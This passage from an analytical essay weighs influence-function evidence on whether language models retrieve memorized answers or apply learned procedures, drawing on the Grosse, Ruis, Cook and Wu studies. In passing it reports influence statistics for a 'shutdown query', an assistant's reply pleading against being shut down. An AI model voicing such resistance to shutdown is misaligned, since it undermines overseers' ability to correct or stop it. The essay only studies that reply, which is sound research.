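Keeping the completions fixed across model sizes also created a problem, because the smallest model might never have written answers like these. A model has large gradients for a completion to which it assigns very low probability, and the smallest model's influence scores are indeed far higher. For the parody query, in which the assistant jokes that Justin Bieber is prime minister of Canada, the highest-ranked documents that Grosse and colleagues show have scores of 2.57 for the smallest model and 0.096 for the largest. For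 the babysitting problem, the article about German politics has a score of 9.9 in the smallest model. Taken literally, that score means one more copy of the article would make the correct solution about 20,000 times as probable, which is not believable.

When a model can't solve a problem, the easiest way to make the solution more probable is to make the solution's unusual words more probable, so documents that repeat those words rank high in influence. The contrast between the smallest and largest models may therefore reflect whether they can do the task, and size may matter only because larger models can do more.

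The Command R study fits this explanation. Ruis and colleagues let each model write its own completions and chose tasks it could usually do. Their smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, is close in size to the second-smallest Anthropic model, yet pages with the slope formula ranked high for most of its slope questions. The larger Command R model was weaker at linear equations, and the evidence for a shared procedure was weakest there, despite the model's size.

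### How widely influence is spread

Grosse and colleagues found that influence is spread over many documents, but a small minority contribute much more than the rest. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. They call this measure crude because it ignores documents with negative influence.

They also examined the top 500 of 5 million documents for eight queries on the largest model. The scores mostly followed a power law, in which the density of documents with score x is proportional to x to the power −α. The score of the document at rank r then falls as

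$$\text{score}(r) \propto r^{-1/(\alpha-1)}$$

For the shutdown query, α was 2.28, so the exponent is −0.78 and the document ranked 100th has about 3% of the influence of the top one. For reasoning questions in the larger Command R model, the average exponent was −0.36, which gives the 100th document 19% of the top one's influence. Influence was therefore spread much more evenly for the questions about slopes and linear equations than for the shutdown reply. This would make sense if worked mathematics is common in the corpus and stories about computers pleading are rare.

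No document scored above 1 for any of the eight queries, while each completion contains much more than 1 nat of information. Grosse and colleagues infer that the model learned these completions from the combined effect of many documents. They also found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence, apart from famous quotations and passages they had chosen to test memorization.

Those quotations show why small, widely spread influence can't rule out memorization. One query is the first half of the opening sentence of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, and the completion is the second half. The model has obviously memorized the sentence, and all of the top 100 documents contain it or something nearly identical. Yet the highest score is only 0.009, about a ninth of the top score for Natalia's clips, presumably because the sentence is so common that one more copy makes little difference.

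The Tolstoy query also bears on whether influence functions could detect a memorized step such as 3 × 7 = 21. Extra copies of the sentence had very little influence but still ranked highest, because other documents had even less. This is some evidence that documents containing very common answers would also rank high if a model had memorized those answers. But the Tolstoy completion consists only of the memorized text, whereas a worked solution also contains formulas and explanations. Pages that affect those parts could outrank a page with the multiplication.

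### The middle layers

The curvature approximation treats layers as independent, so each influence score is the sum of contributions from each layer. Grosse and colleagues averaged these contributions over the top 500 documents for each of 50 queries and found that influence was spread almost evenly across the layers of the largest model.

Influence was concentrated in different layers for different queries: the upper layers, which are closest to the model's output, for famous quotations and simple facts, and the middle layers for Natalia's problem, the binary search and translation. In the smallest model, the mathematical and programming queries showed no clear pattern, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the model's weaker understanding of them.

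This supports the view that large models treat reasoning differently from recall, and it doesn't depend on interpreting the documents. However, the evidence covers only a few queries, and the scores leave out the attention layers. Translation and problem solving also produce longer completions than naming a fact, so length could contribute to the difference.

The researchers then ranked documents using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. For the query about how inflation is measured, the top documents from the lower and upper thirds both mention the consumer price index. The top document from the middle third surveys economic indicators such as consumer confidence and personal spending, but doesn't mention the index. Grosse and colleagues regard the middle layers as the source of the most abstract generalization. In this example, the more abstract document doesn't contain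 the answer, so abstraction can also mean that a document is less specific.

### When the order is reversed

Although the large model tolerates different wording, Grosse and colleagues noticed that influential documents for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" almost always mention the office before the name. To test whether this order mattered, they invented facts the models could not have seen, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and wrote new documents about them.

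Documents that reworded the sentence kept their influence as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", influence fell sharply. The remaining influence stayed the same when the researchers deleted everything about the presidency, so it came from the name alone. A second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called gleem, gave the same result.

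The effect also appears in translation. The most influential documents for an English-to-Mandarin query mostly have English text followed by its Mandarin translation. Reversing the order generally reduced their influence by a factor of at least ten. In Grosse and colleagues' example, the score fell from 0.116 to 0.030, only slightly above the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone. They found the same trend at different model sizes.

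They suggest an explanation based on how a transformer processes text. Its lower layers represent the words it has already read, and its upper layers predict the next word. Training on a document that begins with Zorald Pfaff changes how the model reads his name, but the query requires the model to produce it. Since the lower and upper layers don't share parameters, learning to read the name doesn't automatically teach the model to produce it.

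This limits the claim of abstraction because a person who understands that Pfaff was the first president can use the fact in either direction. The scores suggest that larger models depend less on exact wording but still learn a one-way association from what comes first to what follows. For example, a page with "3 × 7 = 21" might help a model complete "3 × 7 =", while a page that says 21 is the product of 3 and 7 might not. A model with a general grasp of multiplication should benefit from both.

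The method may partly explain this limit. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that real training could connect the two directions in ways that a local estimate misses. If so, the scores would also be an unreliable measure of how abstract a model's knowledge is.

### The two Command R models

Ruis and colleagues had only two model sizes, but they gave both models the same slope questions, which offer the closest comparison. These are the results for documents that give the rule for calculating a slope:

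| Among the top 100 documents | 7B | 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope queries with at least one such document | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Total appearances | 38 | 51 |
| Different documents | 18 | 8 |
| Average appearances per document | 2.1 | 6.4 |

Each page with the rule was influential for about three times as many questions for the larger model as for the smaller one. We would expect this if the larger model had a more general method that it applied to every pair of points. But its solutions may also have been more uniform. If a model writes nearly the same sentences each time, the same pages will rank high whatever method it uses. Researchers could separate the two explanations by scoring the same written solutions with both models. Both models can solve these problems, so this would avoid the difficulty with Anthropic's smallest model.

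The correlation of only 0.02 between the two models' scores for the same prompts could reflect either different ways of learning or noisy scores.

Noise that varies from one query to the next can't be the main reason the two models' scores don't correlate more strongly, at least for slope questions. Scores for some pairs of slope questions correlate at 0.96 within the larger model and at 0.88 within the smaller one, which would be impossible if each score contained a large random error of its own. Errors small enough to be consistent with these figures would still allow a correlation of about 0.9 between the models.

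Other errors could affect all of a model's queries in the same way. Each model has its own curvature matrix, estimated from a sample of documents, and its own parameters, which depend partly on randomness in its training run. Either could raise or lower a document's score for every slope question for reasons unrelated to model size. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, changing only the random seed scrambled the rankings of individual texts, so two 7-billion-parameter Command R models trained with different seeds might also have had a correlation near zero. Without that comparison, the figure of 0.02 isn't evidence that larger models learn in a different way.

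The average also covers all 5 million documents, most of which are unrelated to the query. The two models' results are much more similar for plainly relevant documents, such as the six formula pages that ranked high for both.

### Whether facts and reasoning diverge

Chang et al. found that as models grew and trained on more text, the documents that influenced a factual answer more often stated the fact. At first this seems to contradict Grosse et al., because a page that states the answer is a very literal source.

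The two findings are compatible if larger models are influenced by more relevant documents, which are only sometimes more abstract. For a question about inflation, the most relevant document is one that explains how economists measure it, and according to the crowdworkers' descriptions, such documents dominate the list only for the largest model. The corpus has no page about a particular word problem, so the most relevant documents are solutions to similar problems. If so, as models grow, they would depend increasingly on specific documents for facts and on general ones for reasoning.

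The evidence from Command R is mixed. Factual and reasoning questions differed more in the amount and variability of influence for the larger model than for the smaller one. Ruis and colleagues found that this held even among questions both models had answered, and they suggest that the larger model learns more efficiently from its data. This is consistent with the contrast between question types growing with model size, but the control queries also had high and variable influence, even though they required no recall.

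The rankings of documents containing answers don't show the same divergence. In the wider search of the sample, documents that stated a fact were more likely to rank near the top for the larger model, which agrees with Chang et al. But so were documents with the answer to a reasoning step. The share of these near the top rose from 21% to 57%, though it should have fallen if larger models depended less on stored steps. The larger model had only seven such documents, and the two models' tasks were partly different, so the rise could easily be due to chance or the choice of questions.

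## Does a procedure learned from examples still count as retrieval?

According to the compiled-from-examples reply, a model that has pieced together a method from formulas, programs and worked examples is still retrieving when it uses that method. Influence scores can't test this reply, because they identify the documents that shaped a model but not the computation it performs.

### Two models trained on the same sums

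Imagine two models trained on the same pages of worked two-digit sums. One stores the sums and interpolates between them. Asked for 47 + 38, it recalls that 46 + 38 = 84 and 48 + 38 = 86, and answers with the number halfway between, 85. The other adds digit by digit. It adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, so it also answers 85.

Neither model could add without the pages of worked sums, so the same pages could rank high for both. Individual sums might matter differently, because the interpolating model depends most on sums with numbers close to those in the question, such as 46 + 38, while the digit-adding model depends most on sums that share a column of digits with it, such as 17 + 68. But a page usually contains both kinds and gets a single score, so the scores may not show this difference.

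The Command R rankings are weak evidence against interpolation between nearby cases. A model that interpolated should depend mostly on sums with similar numbers, but among the top documents for two-step arithmetic, the label for operations on other numbers was about twice as common as the label for similar numbers. Wording or layout could also explain this difference.

More accurate scores wouldn't remove the difficulty. Take two programs that predict y from x, with the training pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6). One program fits the rule y = θx by least squares, keeps only θ and throws the pairs away. The other keeps the pairs and has no rule. For each new x, it computes a weighted sum of the stored answers:

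$$\hat y(x) = \theta x \;\;\text{with}\;\; \theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} \qquad\qquad \hat y(x) = \sum_i \frac{x\,x_i}{\sum_j x_j^2}\; y_i$$

The two expressions are equal for every x and every set of training pairs, so any training pair has exactly the same influence on both programs, even when we measure it by retraining. For example, both programs predict 12 at x = 4, and both predict 12.86 if we add the pair (3, 10) and retrain. Their influences match even though one program applies a rule and the other consults its stored cases each time.

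These two programs also give the same output for every input, so we could tell them apart only by looking at how they work. The two adding models are easier to tell apart because they give different answers outside the range of their training sums. If the interpolating model can only average stored answers, it can never give an answer larger than the largest one it stored. The digit-adding model can add 4,712 and 3,805 by repeating the same operation in more columns.

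### What would count against the reply

If every method learned from data counts as retrieval, no finding about training data could refute the retrieval view. Answers at the top of the influence rankings would support it, and so would formulas, code or worked examples with other numbers. Almost everything a trained model can do comes from its training data, so this definition makes almost all of it retrieval. That may be true, but we can't use it to predict how a model will handle a new problem, which is the main reason for asking.

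The opposing view has a similar weakness. If every relevant document without the answer counts as procedural, almost any ranking without answers is evidence that models reason from procedures. Ruis and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they also expect a model that generalizes to draw on many documents, each with a small and similar effect on many questions. Those who reply that the procedure is compiled from examples accept this description but still call it retrieval.

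To make the reply testable, its supporters would have to name something that a pattern compiled from examples can't do. They could commit to predictions like these:

| Test | A pattern tied to its examples | A general procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers or lengths far from the examples | Accuracy collapses near the edge of the examples | Accuracy declines gradually as the steps add up |
| Common and rare inputs | Accuracy follows how often each input occurred | Accuracy is about the same for equally hard inputs |
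| A rule that the model has read but never seen applied | The model can't apply it | The model can apply it |
| Two methods learned separately | The model can't combine them | The model can combine them |

A decline in accuracy on longer problems isn't enough to show that a model lacks a procedure. A model that adds digit by digit and gets each column right 99% of the time will solve 98% of two-digit sums but only 82% of 20-digit sums. A sudden drop just beyond the length of the longest training examples would be much better evidence than a gradual decline that the model relies on a pattern tied to those examples.

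Kambhampati's Blocks World test with renamed objects also gives a model unfamiliar examples. But it used an already trained model, and researchers can't easily establish what such a model has seen. Training experiments give them more control over that.

### A rule without worked examples

In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can carry out a program after reading only its source code. The paper, which Laura Ruis co-wrote, follows up the finding that code influences mathematical answers.

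The researchers generated 1,000 short Python programs, each of which turns one whole number into another through a random series of operations. One of them, Blaankle, doubles its input and removes any minus sign, so an input of −7 gives 14. Since the names and combinations of operations are invented, the models could not have memorized what Blaankle returns.

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters in two stages. The first stage used the code of 100 programs, with 90 solved problems for each showing the program's output for a given input. The second stage used another 100 programs as code only. Each program's code appeared 30 times, with different sentences around it. The researchers then gave the models inputs for the programs that had appeared only as code.

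The models could evaluate some of these programs. Accuracy rose with model size and fell with program length, but it fell less steeply when the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models wrote out their steps. These two models could sometimes give the result without writing any steps, but the smallest model almost never could.

Cook and colleagues also tested combinations of programs, training models on two programs separately and on a third that feeds the output of one into the other. The Llama models could sometimes work out the result when they wrote down their steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o had some success even without written steps, though the researchers can't rule out hidden work because they had access to the model only through OpenAI's service.

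These results count against the predictions that a model can't apply a rule it has never seen applied and that it can't combine separately learned rules. Retrieval is still involved. Cook and colleagues write that the model must "parametrically retrieve" the definitions of all three programs, meaning recall them from its parameters. It then has to run the programs on a number, and it can't recall the result.

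The ciphers in the same study come closest to a test away from the usual examples. In a Caesar cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The researchers invented variants of three known ciphers. In one, called Alice, each letter moves one place further than the letter before it. GPT-4o could not use any of the invented ciphers before this fine-tuning. The researchers trained it first on ordinary programming problems with solved inputs, then on the source code of the ciphers alone, after which it could encrypt text with what they call reasonable accuracy.

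For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on worked encryptions instead of code. The shifts in these examples followed a bell curve around 13, with a standard deviation of 2, so nearly all of them lay between 8 and 18. This imitates real text, where a shift of 13 is by far the most common. The model trained on examples did better at its best shifts than the model trained on code, but its accuracy varied much more from one shift to another.

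So on the same task, the same model behaved more like a compiled pattern after learning from examples and more like a general procedure after learning from code. Whether a model has a procedure may depend on the kind of document it learned from. However, the experiment covers only three ciphers, with a single training run for each condition.

Overall, the results in *Programming by Backprop* favor learned procedures over patterns compiled from examples of the same task. But supporters of the compiled-from-examples reply could still argue that the models compiled the general skill of following code from examples, since training included runs of many other programs, in the first stage and presumably in pretraining. Cook and colleagues don't claim that their fine-tuning gives models new reasoning abilities, and they describe the programs as combinations of operations that the models already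 understand.

Two other results fit the compiled-from-examples reply better. When the researchers replaced the code with exact descriptions in ordinary English, the 8-billion-parameter model did far worse, although both contained the same rule. Training order also mattered. When the models read the code before seeing solved problems for other programs, ordinary fine-tuning mostly failed. Reinforcement learning worked much better, and even the smallest model trained with it outperformed the largest trained without it.

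Because the order of training matters, the results are hard to apply to pretraining, where code and solved problems are mixed together. When the researchers mixed everything into one stage, the 8-billion-parameter model approached the accuracy of two-stage training only as they added more copies of each program. Real corpora contain many copies of common algorithms, so the same kind of learning is plausible there, but the study doesn't show that it happens.

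### Operations learned from meaningless data

If a model's ability to add consisted only of patterns learned from sums, training it on text without sums shouldn't help it add. Two studies by largely the same group tested this with what they call procedural data, meaning sequences that a simple algorithm generates, such as balanced brackets. Unlike procedural knowledge, these sequences don't describe a method, and they contain no facts.

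Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained very small transformers on one kind of procedural data and then fine-tuned them on a practical task. In the recall task, the model reads 30 pairs of items and has to give the partner of one of them. Addition uses five-digit numbers. Reversed addition uses ten-digit numbers written backward, so that the model meets the digits in the order in which it has to carry. These are average accuracies over ten runs, in percent:

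| First trained on | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Four kinds of bracket, properly nested | 98.3 | 52.7 | 35.7 | 56.3 |
| Four kinds of bracket, not always nested | 7.3 | 54.5 | 87.8 | 61.0 |
| Copying a sequence | 18.8 | 54.7 | 42.7 | 19.9 |
| Removing repeated items | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| A cellular automaton | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.1 | 76.9 |

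A cellular automaton is a row of zeros and ones in which a fixed rule determines each new row from the last. It contains no arithmetic problems, yet models trained first on this data became better at both kinds of addition. The two bracket datasets use the same symbols, but only nested brackets helped with recall, which shows that structure matters. To close a nested bracket, a model has to find the last bracket still open, which resembles looking up a partner in a list. The researchers suggest this explanation but don't have a full account of why each kind of data helps where it does.

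The same table contains large losses, including a drop in sorting accuracy from 82.7% to 19.9% for models that first learned to copy sequences. Shinnick and colleagues found that the useful and harmful parts can lie in different layers. When they kept the copying models' attention layers and reset everything else, accuracy on recall rose from 18.8% to 99.0%. The attention layers apparently contained an operation that carries over to other tasks, while the rest of the model was specific to copying.

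One model combined attention layers from training on repeated items with multilayer perceptron layers from training on the automaton. After fine-tuning, it reached 94.4% on recall, 80.3% on addition, 82.9% on reversed addition and 99.4% on sorting. A single store of answers would not split into useful parts like this.

The Command R scores mostly leave out the attention layers. If procedures in a large model also depend partly on those layers, the scores miss part of what documents contribute to those procedures. Reversed addition was an exception, since its multilayer perceptron layers transferred better than its attention layers.

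In *Procedural Pretraining*, a larger study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues tested simpler explanations for the benefit of training on procedural sequences. When they shuffled the sequences, which keeps the symbols but destroys the structure, accuracy fell back to that of models without this training. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer also removed most of the benefit, so it didn't come merely from starting with weights of a better size. Training models directly to focus their attention more sharply didn't reproduce the benefit either.

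*Procedural Pretraining* then tests larger models, trained on ordinary data after a brief start on procedural data. After starting with 2.1 million procedural tokens, a model reached its usual loss with 55% of the usual data for web text and 67% for code. For mathematical problems, it needed 10.4 million procedural tokens and 86% of the usual data. The benefits continued in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The abstract's figure of 0.1% is 2.1 million tokens as a share of the mathematical dataset. The share is 0.2% for code and 0.3% for web text.

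The saving was smallest for mathematics and largest for web text. One might expect the opposite if procedural data mainly taught models to reason. Jiang and colleagues had also expected code and mathematics to be well suited to large gains. The mathematical problems may already contain so much regular structure that the brief start adds little. Loss measures how well a model predicts text in general, so a lower loss need not mean better reasoning.

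Both studies count against the idea that models learn only answers, since a sequence of brackets contains no answer to a sum. But they neither support nor undermine the compiled-from-examples reply. Its supporters can say that the models compiled a pattern for looking back through a sequence and then reused it. The fine-tuning also included examples of each task, and Jiang and colleagues drew their test problems from the same range as the training problems, so a model that interpolated between training examples could have done well on them.

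### Procedures in an external store

In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a model clearly both retrieves something and works something out, which most arguments about retrieval assume are alternatives. They took a public collection of step-by-step solutions and had a language model split each one into smaller questions. The model then wrote a short account of how to solve each question, leaving out the particular calculations. This gave a store of about 32 million procedures, averaging 208 tokens each.

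When another model begins a new problem, the system prompts it to write a search query for a similar but more basic problem. A search program finds the stored questions closest to that query and inserts one of their procedures into the model's reasoning. The model then continues, and the system repeats the process with other procedures. The prompt doesn't include the original solutions, so the model has to apply each procedure to the new problem itself.

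Wu and colleagues tested three open reasoning models on six sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. They compared procedures with other kinds of text. These are averages over all three models and all six sets, with eight attempts at each problem:

| Text added for the model | Attempts counted | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 50.0% |
| Web pages found with Google | All | 51.1% |
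| The beginnings of three related solutions | All | 44.4% |
| A summary of one related solution | All | 45.1% |
| None | Four, favoring shorter ones | 53.3% |
| Stored procedures | Four, favoring shorter ones | 58.0% |

The fair comparison for the procedures is with the baseline that also favors shorter attempts. With 30 attempts, Wu and colleagues report relative improvements of 19.5% over no retrieval and 8.9% over that baseline. In percentage points, the gains are about ten and five, so roughly half of the larger gain does not come from retrieval.

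The beginnings of related solutions lowered accuracy, although they came from the same collection as the procedures. If models reasoned by adapting the closest stored example, one might expect these solutions to help. But they may have failed simply because they were cut off after 256 tokens and contained little of use. Breaking solutions into smaller questions also seems to matter. When the researchers stored one procedure for each whole solution instead, one model's average accuracy on three of the test sets fell from 44.9% to 43.1%.

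Procedures taken only from programming solutions helped this model more than procedures taken only from mathematics, even on the AIME competition problems. Wu and colleagues suggest that programming solutions contain general habits such as dividing a problem into cases and checking the result. The advantage of programming procedures agrees with the prominence of code in the Command R rankings. Document layout can't explain the advantage here, because the system rewrote every procedure in the same form.

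The experiment doesn't support either learned procedures or compiled examples as an account of what happens inside a model, because the store is outside the model. It is useful because it separates finding a procedure from applying it, and the word "retrieval" can blur the two. Finding the procedure is retrieval by any definition. Applying it to numbers it doesn't mention is a further step, which the search program can't do for the model. A model that stores its procedures in its parameters must somehow do both.

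### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers would have to examine a model's computation to find out how it takes the further step. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, did this for programming. They measured how a model's internal activity changes when a request switches from one function to another, using requests in several programming languages. They then added that change to the model's activity for a request in a language left out of these measurements. The model generally wrote the new function in that language, and the program passed the tests. This suggests that the model represents what a program does separately from how it looks.

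As a real counterpart to the two adding models, they also trained two small transformers on the same artificial data. Both reached the same loss, but one could look back only eight tokens at a time. Combining a function and a language in this way worked in 99% of trials with that model and 9% with the other. The other model may have stored the same information somewhere the researchers didn't look, so the low rate doesn't prove that it lacked a reusable representation. But the two models were clearly organized differently inside, despite having the same training data and loss.

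For sums, the comparable evidence would be a part of the network that represents the carried digit, where changing that part changes the next column of the answer in sums of any length. Existing evidence is mixed. Cook and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, who examined the internals of language models and found signs that they solve arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than an algorithm. Many rough rules that each cover some cases would fit the reply that the procedure is compiled from examples better than a single method would.

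### The best replies that remain

A supporter of the retrieval view can point out that none of these experiments shows a large model carrying out a procedure without having been trained on many worked examples. The models that learned Blaankle from its code had already been trained on a large amount of arithmetic and on examples of other programs running. What they learned was also tied to its form, since a rule in Python worked far better than the same rule in English, whereas a person who understands a rule can use it in either form. On this view, larger models have accumulated more patterns at more levels, including patterns for following instructions, and they will keep failing when the form is unfamiliar.

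Someone who thinks models learn procedures can reply that learning a method from examples doesn't make using it retrieval. Children learn to add from worked examples, but we wouldn't say that an adult adding two unfamiliar numbers is retrieving the answer. A method is general if it works on inputs new to its user, works about equally well on rare and common ones, and combines with other methods. The programs and ciphers partly meet these conditions. If a supporter of retrieval accepts that models can do all this but still calls it retrieval, the remaining disagreement is only about the word. Whether models fail on inputs very different from their examples is a factual question, but the Command R questions can't settle it because they use no numbers above 100.
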